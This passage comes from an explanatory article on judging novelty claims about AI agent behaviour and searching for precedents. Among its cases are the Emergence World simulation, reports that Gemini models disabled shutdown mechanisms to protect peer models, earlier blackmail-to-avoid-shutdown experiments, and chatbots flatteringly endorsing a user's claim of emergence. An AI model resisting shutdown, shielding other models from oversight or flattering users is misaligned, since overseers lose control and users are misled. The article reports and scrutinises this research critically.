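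The researchers' best example is Kade, an agent running on Claude. Kade committed no violations in the Claude world. In the mixed world, Flora repeatedly burned down buildings, including Kade's home, and Kade responded by threatening Flora once and stealing from her twice. The researchers call this "normative drift", a shift in an agent's behaviour towards the norms of those around it. Three acts out of 4,122, all against the same arsonist, look more like retaliation. Either way, they would not have appeared in a world where no one burned Kade's home, which supports the argument for testing mixed populations.

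The publicity is much less careful than the paper, in which the researchers also caution that the published runs illustrate what the platform can reveal but don't establish causes or rank the models.

### How the findings changed in the retelling

The description of Mira's vote changed as it spread. The blog post reported one instance, claiming only that it had happened. Verdict quoted the company as calling it the first recorded instance. Ednews' *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* called it a "rare example" and attributed that description to the researchers. "Rare" is a claim about how often such votes occur, which nobody has measured.

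Other reports changed the size or outcome of the experiment:

- Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, gives the correct number of crimes in the Gemini world but reports that Emergence ran five simulations, so readers would assume that each world ran only once.
- Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* turns more than 40 locations within a world into over 40 "distinct virtual environments".
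- Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) opens by saying that the result "each time was chaos", although the Claude world had no recorded crimes and kept all its agents.

The Gemini world had the most crimes, 683 in total. The security company Malwarebytes placed its agents "somewhere in the middle", but that ranking holds only if their survival counts in their favour. The Gemini and Grok worlds both had about 46 crimes a day, although Grok's had a reputation for being worse because it collapsed so quickly. As a share of all actions, violations were slightly more common in the Gemini world (5.3%) than in the Grok world (4.6%).

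The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents with summaries that it labels as AI-generated. One entry, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation*, states that Claude and Gemini "maintained order". That is wrong about Gemini, perhaps because the summary equates survival with order. The entry also lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)", though only simulated agents died.

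A second entry, the OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation*, associates Gemini with arson, theft and violence. It classifies the experiment as an incident with "real realized harm" because virtual communities and property were harmed. The database therefore lists one experiment as two incidents, with conflicting accounts of Gemini. Anyone who uses it to count incidents or look for precedents should read the original study first.

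### Peer preservation and older work on shutdown

In April 2026, Fortune wrote that "peer preservation", the tendency of models to protect other models from shutdown, "had not previously been documented". The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers had given each model a job at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work. If the model did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model.

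Models had interfered with shutdowns before. Fortune's article itself describes experiments in which models even attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This case is new because the models were protecting something other than themselves.

This qualifier is useful because companies increasingly use one model to supervise another, and a supervisor that protects its subordinates is a different problem from one that protects itself. The presence of a peer also changed the results. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of trials without a peer and 31% with one.

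Even if the finding is new, readers need the older work to interpret it. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that much of the earlier self-preservation came from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, it almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language, which rules out the most obvious repeat of the problem. However, the scenarios still centred the task on a shutdown, and the models learned about their peers from documents, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to models that talk to each other.

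A broader search would include research on people. Managers often give generous performance reviews, especially when a bad one would have serious consequences, and psychologists have studied this leniency for decades. Song's team had not yet tested whether models would also be lenient when reviewing human employees. If they are, "peer preservation" may be one case of a more general reluctance to cause harm, which is one of the possible explanations the researchers list.

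### Self-replicating text

Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues made a more precise claim of novelty in their 2024 conference paper, *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*. They repeatedly fed a model's output back to it as the next input. If *M*(*x*) is the model's response to the text *x*, a text copies itself when *M*(*x*) = *x*. A text can also return after a cycle of *p* steps, so that *x<sub>t</sub>* = *x*<sub>*t*−*p*</sub>, where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the text at step *t*. They counted a text as self-replicating only if it appeared at least four times at regular intervals.

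The study tested three small models with 15 random seeds each. Qwen typically reached a self-replicating text after 13 steps and TinyDolphin after 21, while Mistral, the largest of the three, took about 191. Many of the texts were polite offers of help, which prompted another offer in reply.

They then let different models take turns rewriting a small pool of texts. With Qwen and TinyDolphin, successive texts eventually differed by about two characters, mostly because TinyDolphin began each text with a space and Qwen ended each with a line break. When all three models took part, English soon replaced the other languages in the pool, because TinyDolphin answered everything in English. One pool that started with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights ended with a discussion of faulty web-design code.

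Stenzel and colleagues didn't present self-replication itself as a discovery. They cite work from 1994 by Walter Fontana and Leo Buss, who let random mathematical expressions act on one another and found that self-copying ones took over. Other researchers had seen similar results with simple automata and neural networks. Stenzel and colleagues proposed to add text prompts to this list, and noted that their pools were much smaller than those in the older studies. A reader can see exactly what is supposed to be new, and could refute it by finding an earlier experiment with text. (They are bolder elsewhere, suggesting that groups of language models "may provide the very first experimental setup" for studying how ideas begin to evolve.)

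Their paper is a partial precedent for later findings. They reported that conversations between models converge on the same topics and even the same words, a year before Anthropic described the spiritual bliss attractor and two years before Kong and colleagues described semantic collapse. The models and set-ups were very different, so the later findings aren't just repeats. Someone who searched only for "attractor" or "collapse" could easily miss the earlier paper, because it is about "self-replicating prompts".

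### LessWrong's notice and certificates from chatbots

LessWrong receives so many case studies of surprising chatbots that its moderators have a standard notice for rejecting them. In it, they explain that the content is nearly always very similar, that authors are usually wrong about how novel it is, and that most cases look like "Parasitic AI", a term for chatbot personas that draw people into promoting them. In an earlier discussion, *LW is probably not the place for "I asked this LLM (x) and here's what it said!", but where is?*, a moderator was more undecided, noting that such posts are easy to make, which attracts weak ones, but that some are interesting, such as GPT-4 writing a program that prints its own code.

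The notice is a reasonable way to handle a large number of submissions. The moderators have read far more of these reports than any one author, so their view that the reports resemble each other is good evidence against a typical claim to be first. It isn't evidence about whether a particular transcript is genuine, and a filter like this will occasionally reject something new.

One rejected post from November 2025 shows why authors become convinced. Its author had worked with ChatGPT on a legal case for more than 500 days. When asked to reflect on this, the chatbot called its behaviour a "genuine, emergent capability" and added "That's rare." The author then gave documentation of the case to seven chatbots, including Claude, Gemini and Grok, and asked them for ordinary explanations. All seven endorsed the claim of emergence. The author concluded that this might be among the first documented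 cases in the wild, and argued that rival companies had no incentive to praise each other's products.

The author tried hard to be sceptical, and acknowledged that there was only one case and no control group. But ChatGPT had no access to other users' conversations, so it had no basis for judging what was rare. The seven chatbots had the same problem, and they were also judging one author's selection of evidence. Chatbots also tend to agree with the people they are talking to. The commercial rivalry between their makers is irrelevant, because a chatbot's praise for a transcript isn't based on its company's interests.

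Endorsements from seven chatbots are weak evidence of novelty if chatbots endorse most claims. Suppose each would confirm a new behaviour as new 95% of the time and a known one 90% of the time. Even if their verdicts were independent, seven confirmations would multiply the odds that the behaviour is new by only (0.95/0.90)<sup>7</sup>, or about 1.5. The author could have estimated the rate of false confirmations by describing a few well-known behaviours to the chatbots in equally excited language and counting how many they called new.

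Checking a chatbot's verdict against records can change it considerably. For Emergence World, the researchers had a Gemini model flag possible deception, then compared each flag with the credit ledger and other logs. They could confirm only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed world. Some of the others were true statements about real thefts.

Chatbots are more useful for finding precedents than for showing that none exist. If a chatbot names an earlier paper, the author can check whether it exists and matches, but a failure to name one is only weak evidence that there is no precedent.

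### How to search for a precedent

1. Describe the behaviour in a plain sentence without its new name. "Emergent protocol" becomes "two language models shortened their descriptions of objects over repeated rounds". Mira's self-termination becomes "an agent voted for a proposal to remove it from the group".

2. Ask which older fields would have studied this, and what they would have called it. For the shorthand, psychologists write about "referential communication", and computer scientists about "emergent communication" and "naming games". For Mira's vote, a good place to look is games such as Werewolf, in which players vote to eliminate one another. Language models have played it since 2023, and a log in which one of them voted against itself would be a close precedent.

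3. Look beyond journals. Company system cards, code repositories, forum posts and even rejected posts can contain earlier cases. When a promising paper turns up, check both the works it cites and the later works that cite it.

4. Remove the qualifiers one at a time and search again. If there is a precedent for "two chatbots developed a shorthand" but not for "two chatbots developed a shorthand without a reward for brevity", the second is the claim to make.

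5. Test the search. If it misses a related paper that the researcher already knows, it is too narrow. Two people can also search separately and compare their results. If one finds eight related cases, the other finds six, and four are on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. They have found ten between them, so about two are probably still missing. The true number may be higher, because both people are likely to find the famous cases.

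6. Report where, when and in which languages the search took place, which words it used, and the closest case it found.

In the invented study, the result might read: "On 5 December 2026 we searched Google Scholar, LessWrong and AI companies' system cards, in English, for reports of language models shortening their messages to each other without instructions or rewards for doing so. We found none. The closest was GlossoGen, where slow communication harmed the patient."
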